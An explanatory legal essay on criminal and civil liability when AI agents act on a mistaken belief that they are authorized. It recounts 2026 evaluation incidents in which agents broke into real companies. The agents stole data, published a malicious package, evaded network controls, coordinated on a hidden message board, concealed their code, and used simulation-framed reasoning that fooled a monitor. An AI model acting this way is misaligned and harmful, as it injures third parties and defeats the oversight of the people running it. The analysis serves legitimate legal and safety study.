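# Legal responsibility when an AI agent acts on a mistaken belief that it is authorized

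## What does it mean for an AI agent to be mistaken about its permission?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions on computers, over many steps, to complete a task. Some of those actions are lawful only with permission. The clearest example is entering another organisation's computer system, and lawyers use the word "authorization" for permission to do so from someone entitled to give it. In 2026, several AI agents broke into real systems during security tests, and in some cases their written reasoning treated the break-ins as part of the exercise. Legislators and judges made the law on hacking, mistake and negligence for people, who hold beliefs of their own, and it is unsettled whose belief counts when software acts.

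People made this kind of mistake long before AI agents existed. Suppose a customer who has lost her keys asks a locksmith to open 14 Mill Road. He misreads the order, drives to 41 Mill Road and drills out a stranger's lock. He meant to open that door, and he had permission to open number 14, but nobody with a right to number 41 had given him permission to open it.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a similar case involving Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a security test in which the participant must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The target was a made-up company, but its name matched a real website's domain, the test machine had an unintended internet connection, and Claude broke into the real company.

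### Four mistakes

The locksmith was wrong about which house he was at. An AI agent can make the same kind of mistake, and it can also be wrong about whether its surroundings are real, how far its task extends, and who has the power to permit what it does. The law may treat these errors differently.

An agent can be mistaken about reality, as when it wrongly believes that it is in a simulation. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that its environment was simulated and had no internet access. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, compares this to a new associate at a law firm who is told that every file is a training exercise and then receives a live client's file. The associate will probably handle it like the others, at least until something in it suggests the client is real. If the agent's belief were true, there would be no owner whose permission it needed. This mistake also tends to start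 with a person, such as whoever briefed the associate or wrote the prompt.

In a mistake about identity ("this is the assigned target"), as in the locksmith's case, the permission is genuine but applies to a different object. In a later and longer assessment, Anthropic concluded that the model in the shared-name case, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that the company was real. It continued because it assumed that a company with the right name, reachable from the exercise network, must be part of the exercise. A single run can therefore begin with a mistake about reality and continue on a mistake about identity or scope, and an excuse that covers the start of an attack may not cover its later stages.

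Scope is the set of systems that a test or task permits the agent to touch. An agent mistakes its scope when it wrongly believes that something is included in the task, like a locksmith at the correct house who opens the safe as well as the front door. Agency law, the body of rules on people who act for others, has a doctrine for this problem. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes implied authority, which covers whatever the representative "reasonably understands" the job to need. Someone told to ship a parcel for at most $100 may reasonably choose a $95 courier over the $75 post, but someone who spends $150 has exceeded the authority given and becomes personally liable for the excess. Software cannot bear that liability. Implied authority also cannot exceed what the person granting it could authorize, so a customer's order cannot permit the locksmith to enter the neighbour's house.

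Finally, an agent may be mistaken about who can give permission, as when it wrongly believes that its user can allow an action. People get into trouble over this too. In 2019, two security testers set off an alarm at the Dallas County Courthouse in Iowa. The state's court system had hired them and authorized physical tests at five locations, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026). The deputies who answered the alarm looked at their papers and seemed satisfied. Then the sheriff arrived, insisted that only he could authorize such work in the courthouse, and had both men charged with felony burglary, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). The charges were reduced to misdemeanours and eventually dropped, and the two men received a $600,000 settlement.

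The AI counterpart is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose browser agent shops on Amazon for its customers. The customers had agreed to this, but Amazon had refused permission. In March 2026, a federal district court distinguished the user's consent from the platform's authorization and sided with Amazon. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, reports that the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit undid that ruling in August because the user, rather than Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. Whether a user's consent is enough is largely a question of law, and a mistake about the law excuses a defendant far less often than a mistake about the facts.

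### Crimes, civil wrongs and states of mind

The same act can be both a crime and a civil wrong. A crime is a wrong that the state prosecutes and a court may punish with prison or a fine. The prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. A civil wrong is one for which the injured party sues, usually for money or an order to stop, and that party need only show that its account is more likely true than not.

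The locksmith has probably committed no criminal trespass, but he still owes the stranger for the door. The ALI Adviser's *Trespass to Land* presents a 2021 draft from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that writes summaries of US law and model statutes. Under the draft, criminal trespass typically requires proof that the defendant knew he lacked permission or recklessly disregarded the lack of it. Civil trespass requires only that he meant to be on that piece of land, even if he did not know it belonged to someone else. The American Bar Association's *Elements of Trespass Claim* also accepts that a person can be civilly liable despite a mistaken belief. If the locksmith's mistake was reasonable, he does not owe punitive damages, the extra sum that many courts may add for wilful misconduct.

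Criminal lawyers rank states of mind by culpability, and the one a crime requires is called its mens rea. The standard US ranking comes from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. Pennsylvania adopted nearly the same wording in *§ 302. General requirements of culpability*, with "intentionally" in place of the Code's "purposely". The ranking applies to permission as follows.

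| State of mind | What the person thinks about permission | The locksmith at number 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Enters deliberately, aware or hoping that permission is missing | Wants to get into a stranger's house and uses the job order as cover |
| Knowledge | Is aware that permission is missing | Sees 41 on the door and 14 on the order, and drills |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is missing | Suspects that he has the wrong house and drills without phoning the customer |
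| Negligence | Should notice such a risk and does not | Never looks at the number |
| Strict liability | Anything at all; fault is irrelevant | Checked everything, but a prankster had swapped the number plates |

Proof of a higher state of mind always satisfies a requirement for a lower one. For both recklessness and negligence, the Code requires a "gross deviation" from proper conduct, which is more than the ordinary carelessness that supports a civil negligence claim. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. A sincere but foolish belief therefore still protects against a charge that requires knowledge.

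A mistake of fact is a false factual belief that, if true, would make the conduct lawful or less serious. It helps a defendant when it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. An honest mistake, even an unreasonable one, defeats a charge that requires knowledge. A charge of negligence is defeated only by a reasonable mistake, which a careful person could also have made. No mistake defeats strict liability.

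Hacking statutes prohibit unauthorized access to computers, much as trespass law prohibits unauthorized entry onto land. The main federal hacking statute in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. Its broadest offence covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. Protected computers include any machine used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means almost any machine on the internet. A person exceeds authorized access by entering with permission and then obtaining or altering information that the permission does not cover.

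The Act's penalties for damage increase with the offender's level of intent. Someone who knowingly transmits malicious code and intentionally causes damage faces up to ten years in prison for a first offence, if the harm is of a listed kind. The maximum is five years for intentional unauthorized access that recklessly causes damage of the same kind, and one year for intentional unauthorized access that merely results in damage and loss.

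Victims can also sue under the CFAA, for instance when their losses reach $5,000 within a year. But they must show a violation of the same section, so a hacked company faces the same rule on mistakes as a prosecutor. The owner of number 41, by contrast, can win without proving that the locksmith knew anything. Congress also barred suits under the Act for negligent design of software, so a company claiming that an agent was carelessly built or tested must rely on ordinary negligence law.

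### Developer, evaluator, deployer, user

Four parties may have contributed to an agent's mistake. The developer is the company that trains the model. The evaluator designs or runs a test of it. The deployer uses an agent in its own operations or offers it to customers, and the user gives the agent its task. In the Amazon case, Perplexity is the deployer and the shopper is the user.

One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concerns internal tests in which OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was both the developer and the evaluator. If a software company's engineers hand their work to a model the company built, the company is the developer, the deployer and, through its staff, the user.

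A role can also be split between companies. Anthropic developed Claude and wrote the prompt stating that there was no internet access, while an outside firm, Irregular, built the practice environment, which did have access. According to Anthropic, neither company knew about the open connection. Splitting the work this way makes a mistake more likely because the people who describe the environment to the agent are not the people who configured it. It also makes it harder to find any one person who had the knowledge that a statute requires.

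### What "belief" means for software

Calling an agent mistaken means describing what its written reasoning and conduct express. Current models write notes as they work, known as a chain of thought. In Anthropic's tests, these notes repeatedly described real systems as simulated.

The notes alone are weak evidence. Anthropic has since written that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. Its researchers reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from the point where it was about to commit to publishing a malicious software package, and added signs that the internet around it was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on acting outside the test environment stayed near 45%. Only telling it outright that the host was on the public internet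 stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Jurors, who have to infer a person's state of mind from both words and actions, would face the same difficulty with someone who talked one way and acted another.

Philosophers disagree about the separate question of whether any of this amounts to a mental state. On an interpretationist view, a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that every viable theory of this kind implies that agents built on language models have beliefs, though some versions may imply that thermometers do too. Theories that tie belief to conscious experience give less support to the claim that these agents have beliefs.

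Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its behavior, but not whether the model really has beliefs. They asked a range of models for 16 judgements or decisions on each of 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers and used that number to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. The questions were all of the yes-or-no type and none concerned permission, so the study supports talk of belief only as a useful shorthand.

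Most of the legal analysis can proceed without settling what it means for an agent to be mistaken, because the law applies to persons. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) quotes the Ninth Circuit's view in the Perplexity case that the CFAA "contemplates access by a person" and that the agent is "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) says the hard part is working out which person is responsible. There may be no such person. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns of a gap in which the agent has no legal personhood, the developer did not foresee the crime and the user did not intend it. As developers disclose more incidents, it becomes harder to argue that they did not foresee the crime.

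In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) reports a comparison from Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti: an owner who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, because he knew what it could do. On that approach, the question is what the companies knew and what guardrails they had. The agent's reasoning is still useful as evidence. For example, if the agent noted overnight that its target looked real, a court can ask who was reading its notes at the time.

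## What happened when agents broke into real systems during tests in 2026?

Anthropic discovered the break-ins by reviewing old test records. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed what its models had done at Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar incidents in its own tests, and it halted all its cybersecurity evaluations by the end of that day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Four of the six runs involved the same company. By the time Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

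Irregular had built all the exercises, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic had left the internet connection open. In its prompt, Anthropic wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. A realistic-looking target would have been only weak evidence that a system was real, since these exercises often include realistic details. The models also ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic puts on its public products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic has since acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the logs live, might have prevented the incidents. It also thinks Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had listed which systems were in scope.

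In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs in all, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

### When each model's view of its target changed

Anthropic numbered the actions in each run, so readers can tell roughly when a model's written reasoning changed and what the model did next.

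Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking its assigned target, a fictional company's chat application, without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else belonging to that company and found a real firm with nearly the same name. At action 1,820 it wrote that this was a real website. It downloaded the users' email addresses and noted at action 1,863 that it had 433 real addresses. It then read the users' data, deleted an account and copied chat histories, stopping only when the company's server no longer responded. In all four runs against this company, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but kept going. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

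Anthropic's researchers later replayed one of these runs and interrupted it with questions. The model answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorized to be there. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no such permission. In replays of the key moments, its reasoning raised ownership or permission unprompted only 1.5% of the time.

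The supposed permission still seems to have affected what Opus 4.7 did. When the researchers added a record showing that the company had been in business for years, the model acted against the company in about two-thirds of replays, as before. When they added a banner saying that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and nearly all the remaining activity was reading rather than altering or probing. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero. This case would give a lawyer better evidence than the others that an agent had acted on a mistake about permission, because changing the apparent permission changed the conduct.

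Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30. By action 69 it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that the fictional company would install it. At action 81 it wrote "smells like the REAL internet" about the site's defences against bots. In its next step it wrote that publishing on the real registry would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Its reasons were that it did not recognise the authorities vouching for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and that the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as a sign of staging.

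The model took more than 1,300 further actions to publish the package. PyPI required an email address, the email providers required a phone number, and the model tried to get money to pay for one before it found a free provider that did not require one. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes that all belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of these systems leaked credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The model dismissed the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise.

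Anthropic admitted in July that a human participant going to these lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer just a test. The company wrote that Claude's conduct fell short of what it should have been, regardless of what Claude believed.

As the run went on, the model also became less likely to acknowledge, when questioned, that its actions might affect real systems. It did so in 88% of replays shortly after it committed to the plan, about 15% by action 250, and close to zero when it published the package. A court asking what this agent "knew" would therefore get different answers for the moment of planning and the moment of harm, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown between the two.

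In one replay, the researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. They asked why it was going ahead, given that it had said it would not do this to a real target. It called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1 and 2%. When the researchers pressed it this way across many replays, it ended up claiming to be completely certain the target was not real in 56% of them, and stopped or scaled back in 7%. A person who gave the first answer and carried on would have trouble denying awareness of the risk. Whether a 5% risk is "substantial" enough for recklessness would depend partly on how much harm was at stake.

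The internal research model, which Anthropic has not named, did much more to check its surroundings. Its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model went looking for it and reached the internet. Between actions 597 and 628, it tested whether the internet was real. It found genuine security certificates, but also oddities such as replies that seemed to arrive too fast, and decided it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets, assumed the machines near its own were other competitors' practice targets, and broke into one company's systems. At action 1,238 it recognised the company as real, declared it out of scope and stopped.

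Anthropic said in July that stopping unprompted was the behaviour it most wanted to see. But when its researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. When they gave it a command for ending a task that had become impossible, and promised no penalty for using it, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

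In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had a command for ending the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped it from working. The model first tried to end the task after accidentally cutting off its own target, and it tried seven more times. Between attempts, it broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. It never described its surroundings as simulated. In 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the machines as part of the exercise, and in 1% it considered that they might belong to somebody unrelated to it. It never raised the question of whether it had permission. Anthropic has studied this incident in less depth than the others and considers it less worrying, largely because the model kept trying to stop.

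### Was the belief reasonable?

In July, Anthropic wrote that its prompt and the open connection had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that real systems were simulations. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, but by September it had changed its mind.

Much of the new evidence came from researchers showing each output that Mythos 5 had received during its run, on its own, to a fresh copy of the same model. The fresh copies judged that 79% of these outputs were probably from real systems, but Mythos 5 had clearly said so for only about 1% during the run. The internal model had read 31% of its evidence as real while deliberating, compared with 66% for fresh copies. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified continuing.

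This weakens the claim that the belief was reasonable, but the comparison is not quite the legal one. The law would compare the model with a careful person who had read Anthropic's prompt, and the fresh copies saw the evidence without it. Some of the gap may therefore come from trusting a false statement by the people running the test, which is easier to excuse than ignoring a warning.

Anthropic also accuses its models of "recklessness" and calls Mythos 5's assessment of its situation "negligent", but it does not use either word in its legal sense. It uses "recklessness" to mean a tendency to keep working at a task even when this could cause harm. Criminal recklessness requires awareness of a risk, which the researchers could not establish in Mythos 5. They also found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words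 gave a "this is real" signal for 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called its environment simulated. The tools' output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. The model also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described their question as a private note that its operators would not read (27% of the time, against 13%).

Mythos 5's written reasoning could also mislead a supervisor. Anthropic later ran an automated monitor over the transcript, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions because the reasoning described a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences. When the researchers hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

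The researchers also built a simulated version of the exercise to see whether other models would make the same mistake. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about a third. In every harmful run, the model treated something about the situation as fake. It was right in these tests, and the software running them was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use.

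Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wrote the misleading prompt, though its second account is more critical of its models than its first. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript. It has also signed an agreement giving METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and staff for an investigation. The initial term is eight weeks, which the two can extend.

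### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's agents defeated security controls to get one. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI says in its technical report that from 8 July the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal server that supplied them with software. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect to the outside, and the agent got around them.

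The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tests. They used login credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed online, then exploited flaws in the company's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its production machines, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator access to a group of servers. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public in a more restricted form, did some.

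According to OpenAI's chronology of the intrusion, the agents were trying to solve their tests, but it does not describe any belief that Hugging Face had allowed them in. OpenAI calls their actions misaligned with the goals of the tasks. Someone defending the agents could suggest that an agent told to exploit security flaws mistook the barriers around it for part of the test. That might explain why it left the test environment, but it is a much less convincing explanation for why it used strangers' credentials at another company.

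METR (2026) independently reviewed this incident. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. They describe a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated through an unsanctioned "message board" they had improvised on the software server. The agents used it to leave each other notes, tools and stolen credentials.

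OpenAI had more warning than Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was using the message board and that there had been forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the server to leave messages and move around the network. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity caused the server to fail on 4 July, and the next day investigators found that someone had taken it over with administrator rights. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again.

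OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand what the messages between agents meant. It did not connect its models to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it publicly. Several OpenAI employees each knew part of what was happening, and a claimant would have to persuade a court to combine what they knew. At Anthropic, nobody seems to have known that the connection was open.

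### Agents with permission to be online

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and adds that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

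In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press a project volunteer to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. When someone challenged the code publicly, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. AISI found no resulting harm.

These agents were allowed to use the internet but not to attack people on it, so any mistake about their authorization was mainly about its scope. AISI contributed to any such mistake by not telling the agents to leave outsiders alone and, in some runs, by using a faulty prompt that led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task within its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

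Prosecutors often treat a cover-up as evidence that a person knew they were doing wrong. A cover-up is harder to interpret here, because an agent that believes it is playing an attacker in an exercise might cover its tracks as part of the role. AISI could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports on simulated repeats of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. AISI (2026) now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

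The list of incidents is incomplete. For example, ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* mentions a similar admission from Meta.

People can also deliberately give an agent a false belief. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. The operators had told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was doing defensive testing. They knew this was false, so a prosecutor would not need to establish what Claude believed to show that a person had a guilty mind.

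The table compares the cases by the kind of mistake involved, if there was one.

| Incident | Kind of mistake | Who or what caused it | What the agent did when evidence appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Identity: took a third party's machine for part of the exercise | Open connection; the model cut off its own target; Anthropic's command for ending the task failed | Briefly considered that the machines might be unrelated, then continued |
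| Claude Opus 4.7 | Identity and scope: assumed that a real company was included | Anthropic's prompt; open connection; a fictional name that matched a real one | Recognised the company as real and continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5, package upload | Reality: called the internet a simulation | Anthropic's prompt; open connection; the model's own biased reasoning | Suspected the truth, argued itself out of it and published the package |
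| Anthropic's internal research model | Reality, then identity: thought it was in a replica among other competitors' targets | Anthropic's prompt; open connection; a target that shut down mid-task; the model's own biased reasoning | Tested its surroundings and drew the wrong conclusion; stopped once it recognised a real company |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | No belief in permission reported | The agents broke through the controls; OpenAI had missed earlier warnings | Got around a refused connection and continued |
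| AISI's tests, July 2026 | Scope, and possibly reality | Deliberate internet access; no instruction to leave outsiders alone; a faulty prompt in some runs | In the worst case, disguised its earlier activity when challenged |
| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | Who can give permission: the operators posed as a security firm | The operators, deliberately | Carried out intrusions for the operators |

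## When does a mistake about permission excuse a human being?

Suppose a human security tester had read Anthropic's prompt, believed it, and broken into the same companies. If the charge required knowledge, criminal law would probably excuse him for as long as he honestly thought the systems were simulated. The companies could still sue him, because trespass law holds people liable for most mistakes about permission, including reasonable ones.

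### How a mistake defeats a criminal charge

Under § 2.04 of the *Model Penal Code*, a mistake helps a defendant only if it rules out the required state of mind. A lawyer applying this section splits the offence into its elements, such as entering a building and lacking permission to be there, and compares the state of mind the statute requires for each element with what the defendant believed. The Mill Road locksmith meant to go through the door of number 41, so his mistake does not help him on the element of entry. It helps him a great deal on the element of permission, because a man who sincerely thinks he has permission cannot also know that he lacks it.

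The section also covers ignorance, so a person who never thinks about permission is in much the same position as one who is mistaken about it. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never raised the question of permission in its notes. A human who worked that way would be ignorant rather than mistaken, but still wouldn't know that permission was missing.

A mistake is less likely to excuse someone when the crime requires only recklessness. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Report 3 First Draft Mistake Deliberate Ignorance Intoxication*, a draft for a new criminal code in Washington, D.C., proposes that a reasonable mistake rules out recklessness, but an unreasonable one does so only if the person did not make it recklessly. If the locksmith noticed that the house number didn't match, suspected he was at the wrong house and persuaded himself that the customer must have written the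 number down wrongly, his mistake may be reckless. This matters because the Model Penal Code treats recklessness as sufficient whenever a statute names no state of mind.

People often make such mistakes because somebody else has reassured them. In *State of New Jersey v. Ronald Sexton*, decided in 1999, the defendant had shot and killed a friend who, he said, had told him the gun was not loaded. The court treated his belief as relevant to whether he had been reckless, and noted that in most states the prosecution must disprove a mistake of fact beyond reasonable doubt. New Jersey's statute also requires the mistake to be reasonable, which the Model Penal Code does not. The case closely resembles Anthropic's prompt, since in both someone who seemed likely to know had described a dangerous act as harmless. But finding out whether a network is real may take a tester much longer than the few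 seconds needed to check a gun's chamber.

A mistake does not clear someone who would still have been committing a crime if his belief had been true. Under the Code, a burglar who breaks into a house thinking it is a shop is guilty only of the less serious offence he thought he was committing. This rule would do little for a hacker who sets out to rob one company and reaches another by accident, because the two offences are equally serious.

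The Code's trespass offence applies only to people who know they have no right to enter. It also gives a defence to anyone who reasonably believed that the owner, or someone else with power to admit them, would have let them in. A neighbour who climbs through a window to turn off an overflowing bath can use this defence even though nobody gave her permission.

### Honest belief and reasonable belief

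The older common law required a mistake to be reasonable as well as honest. Australian courts still use the traditional formula, given in the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Special Bulletin 19* (2008), that a person is not criminally liable if he honestly and reasonably believed in facts that would have made his act innocent. In the classic English case, *R v Tolson* (1889), a woman remarried after hearing that her husband had gone down with a ship, and prosecutors charged her with bigamy when he turned up alive. The judges quashed her conviction because she had believed, in good faith and on reasonable grounds, that he was dead.

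English courts later stopped requiring reasonable grounds for a mistaken belief in many offences. The student guide *Defence of Mistake in Criminal Law* treats *DPP v Morgan* as the turning point. That case also involved a false assurance. Three men accused of rape said the victim's husband had told them that she would consent and would only pretend to resist. In 1975 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that an honest belief in consent would be enough for an acquittal, however unreasonable the belief was. But it upheld the convictions because no sensible jury would have accepted that the men held such a belief.

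The House of Lords extended this approach in *B. (A Minor) v DPP* (2000). A 15-year-old boy charged with inciting a girl under 14 to commit an act of gross indecency said he had honestly thought she was older. As Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Interactive key cases* explains, the court found no "compellingly clear" sign that Parliament had meant liability to be strict, so the prosecution had to prove that he had no such belief. A year later the Lords confirmed that such a belief needs no reasonable grounds, according to LCCSA's *R v K (2001)*, a case note from a London association of criminal solicitors.

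The case for the honest-belief rule is that criminal punishment is for people who choose to do wrong, and someone who sincerely misreads the situation has not made that choice. The case against it is that it leaves one person to bear the harm of another's carelessness, and gives people less reason to check before they act. Parliament accepted the second argument in rape law, where a defendant's belief in consent has had to be reasonable since 2003. That argument has some force for hacking too, because looking up who owns a website usually takes a few minutes, and breaking into the wrong one can harm thousands of people.

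The two rules differ less in court than they appear to. Jurors have to infer what a defendant believed, and the less reasonable the belief is, the less likely they are to think the defendant held it.

### Mistakes about the law

A mistake about what the criminal law forbids does not excuse a person who knows all the facts. Under the Model Penal Code, the prosecution need not prove that the defendant knew his conduct was an offence or understood the statute that made it one. If a man knows that a company has refused him access to its computers, but enters them because he thinks hacking statutes only cover people who steal passwords, his mistake does not excuse him.

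Many mistakes about permission that seem to be mistakes of law can still excuse a person, however, because Model Penal Code § 2.04 covers mistakes "as to a matter of fact or law" if they rule out the required state of mind. The usual examples concern ownership. In *R v Smith* (1974), a tenant had put up wall panels and laid floorboards to hide his stereo wiring, and tore them out when he left. Under property law, the panels and boards had become part of the building and belonged to his landlord, but he honestly believed they were his. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for criminal damage because this mistake about property law meant he lacked the guilty mind that the offence required.

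A mistake about authority does not always fall clearly on one side of this line. Someone who believes that an Amazon customer can let a browser agent into Amazon's computers might be wrong about who can give permission, which resembles Smith's mistake. Or he might be wrong about what "authorization" means in the hacking statute, in which case he has no excuse under the general rule.

The Code also excuses a person who reasonably relies on an official statement of the law that later proves wrong. The statement can be in a statute, a court decision, an administrative order or grant of permission, or an interpretation from the public body responsible for that law. The defendant must prove this defence on the balance of probabilities. A private company's assurance does not qualify, so a tester who relies on what his employer told him about the law needs a different defence.

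### Wilful blindness

If a person is guilty only when he knows the facts, he has a reason to avoid learning them. Courts address this through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats someone who deliberately avoids the truth as though he knew it.

The leading American statement on deliberate ignorance comes from a patent dispute about deep fryers, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc., et al. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). A Hong Kong manufacturer bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any American patents, without telling him that it had copied SEB's fryer. The lower court had held the manufacturer liable for "deliberate indifference to a known risk". The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too weak (Arner, 2011, *A Summary of the Supreme Court's Global-Tech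 Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A*) and borrowed a stricter test from criminal law. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Court found that the manufacturer met both conditions.

A locksmith who strongly suspects that he is at the wrong house is wilfully blind if he switches off his phone so that the customer cannot correct him, but not if he merely fails to call her. The Model Penal Code's rule on high probability is broader in one respect, because the prosecution need not prove that the defendant took any step to avoid learning the truth.

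A human who had written what the agents wrote would be hard to convict under either version of wilful blindness. Claude Mythos 5's estimate of 5% is not a high probability, and biased reasoning probably does not count as a deliberate step to avoid the truth. Anthropic's internal research model tried to find out the truth by testing whether the internet was real. A prosecutor would do better to argue that such a defendant was reckless, because a much smaller risk can be enough for recklessness.

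### Why a mistaken trespasser still pays

Civil law starts from the owner's loss, so the locksmith still owes the stranger for the door. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, states in § 164 that a mistake of fact or law, however reasonable, does not excuse trespass on land. A surveyor who walks across a boundary because the map is wrong has trespassed, but someone whom a crowd pushes across it has not.

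Section 244 applies the same rule to movable property. The usual teaching case is *Ranson v. Kitner*, decided in Illinois in 1889. Two men hunting wolves shot a dog that looked strikingly like one. The court accepted that they had acted in good faith, but it put the loss on the men who had chosen to shoot rather than on the dog's owner, who had done nothing. They had to pay the owner $50, the jury's valuation of the dog.

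Both sections make an exception for a mistake that the owner induced. Under § 892, words or conduct that another person reasonably understands as consent are "apparent consent", which is as effective as actual consent. In *O'Brien v. Cunard Steamship Co.* (1891), a passenger on a ship to Boston joined a line of people waiting for vaccination and held up her arm to the surgeon. She later sued for assault. The Massachusetts court held that the surgeon was entitled to judge by her behaviour, whatever she privately felt. By the same reasoning, if the owner of 41 Mill Road had seen the locksmith arrive and waved him towards the lock, she could not hold him liable for drilling it.

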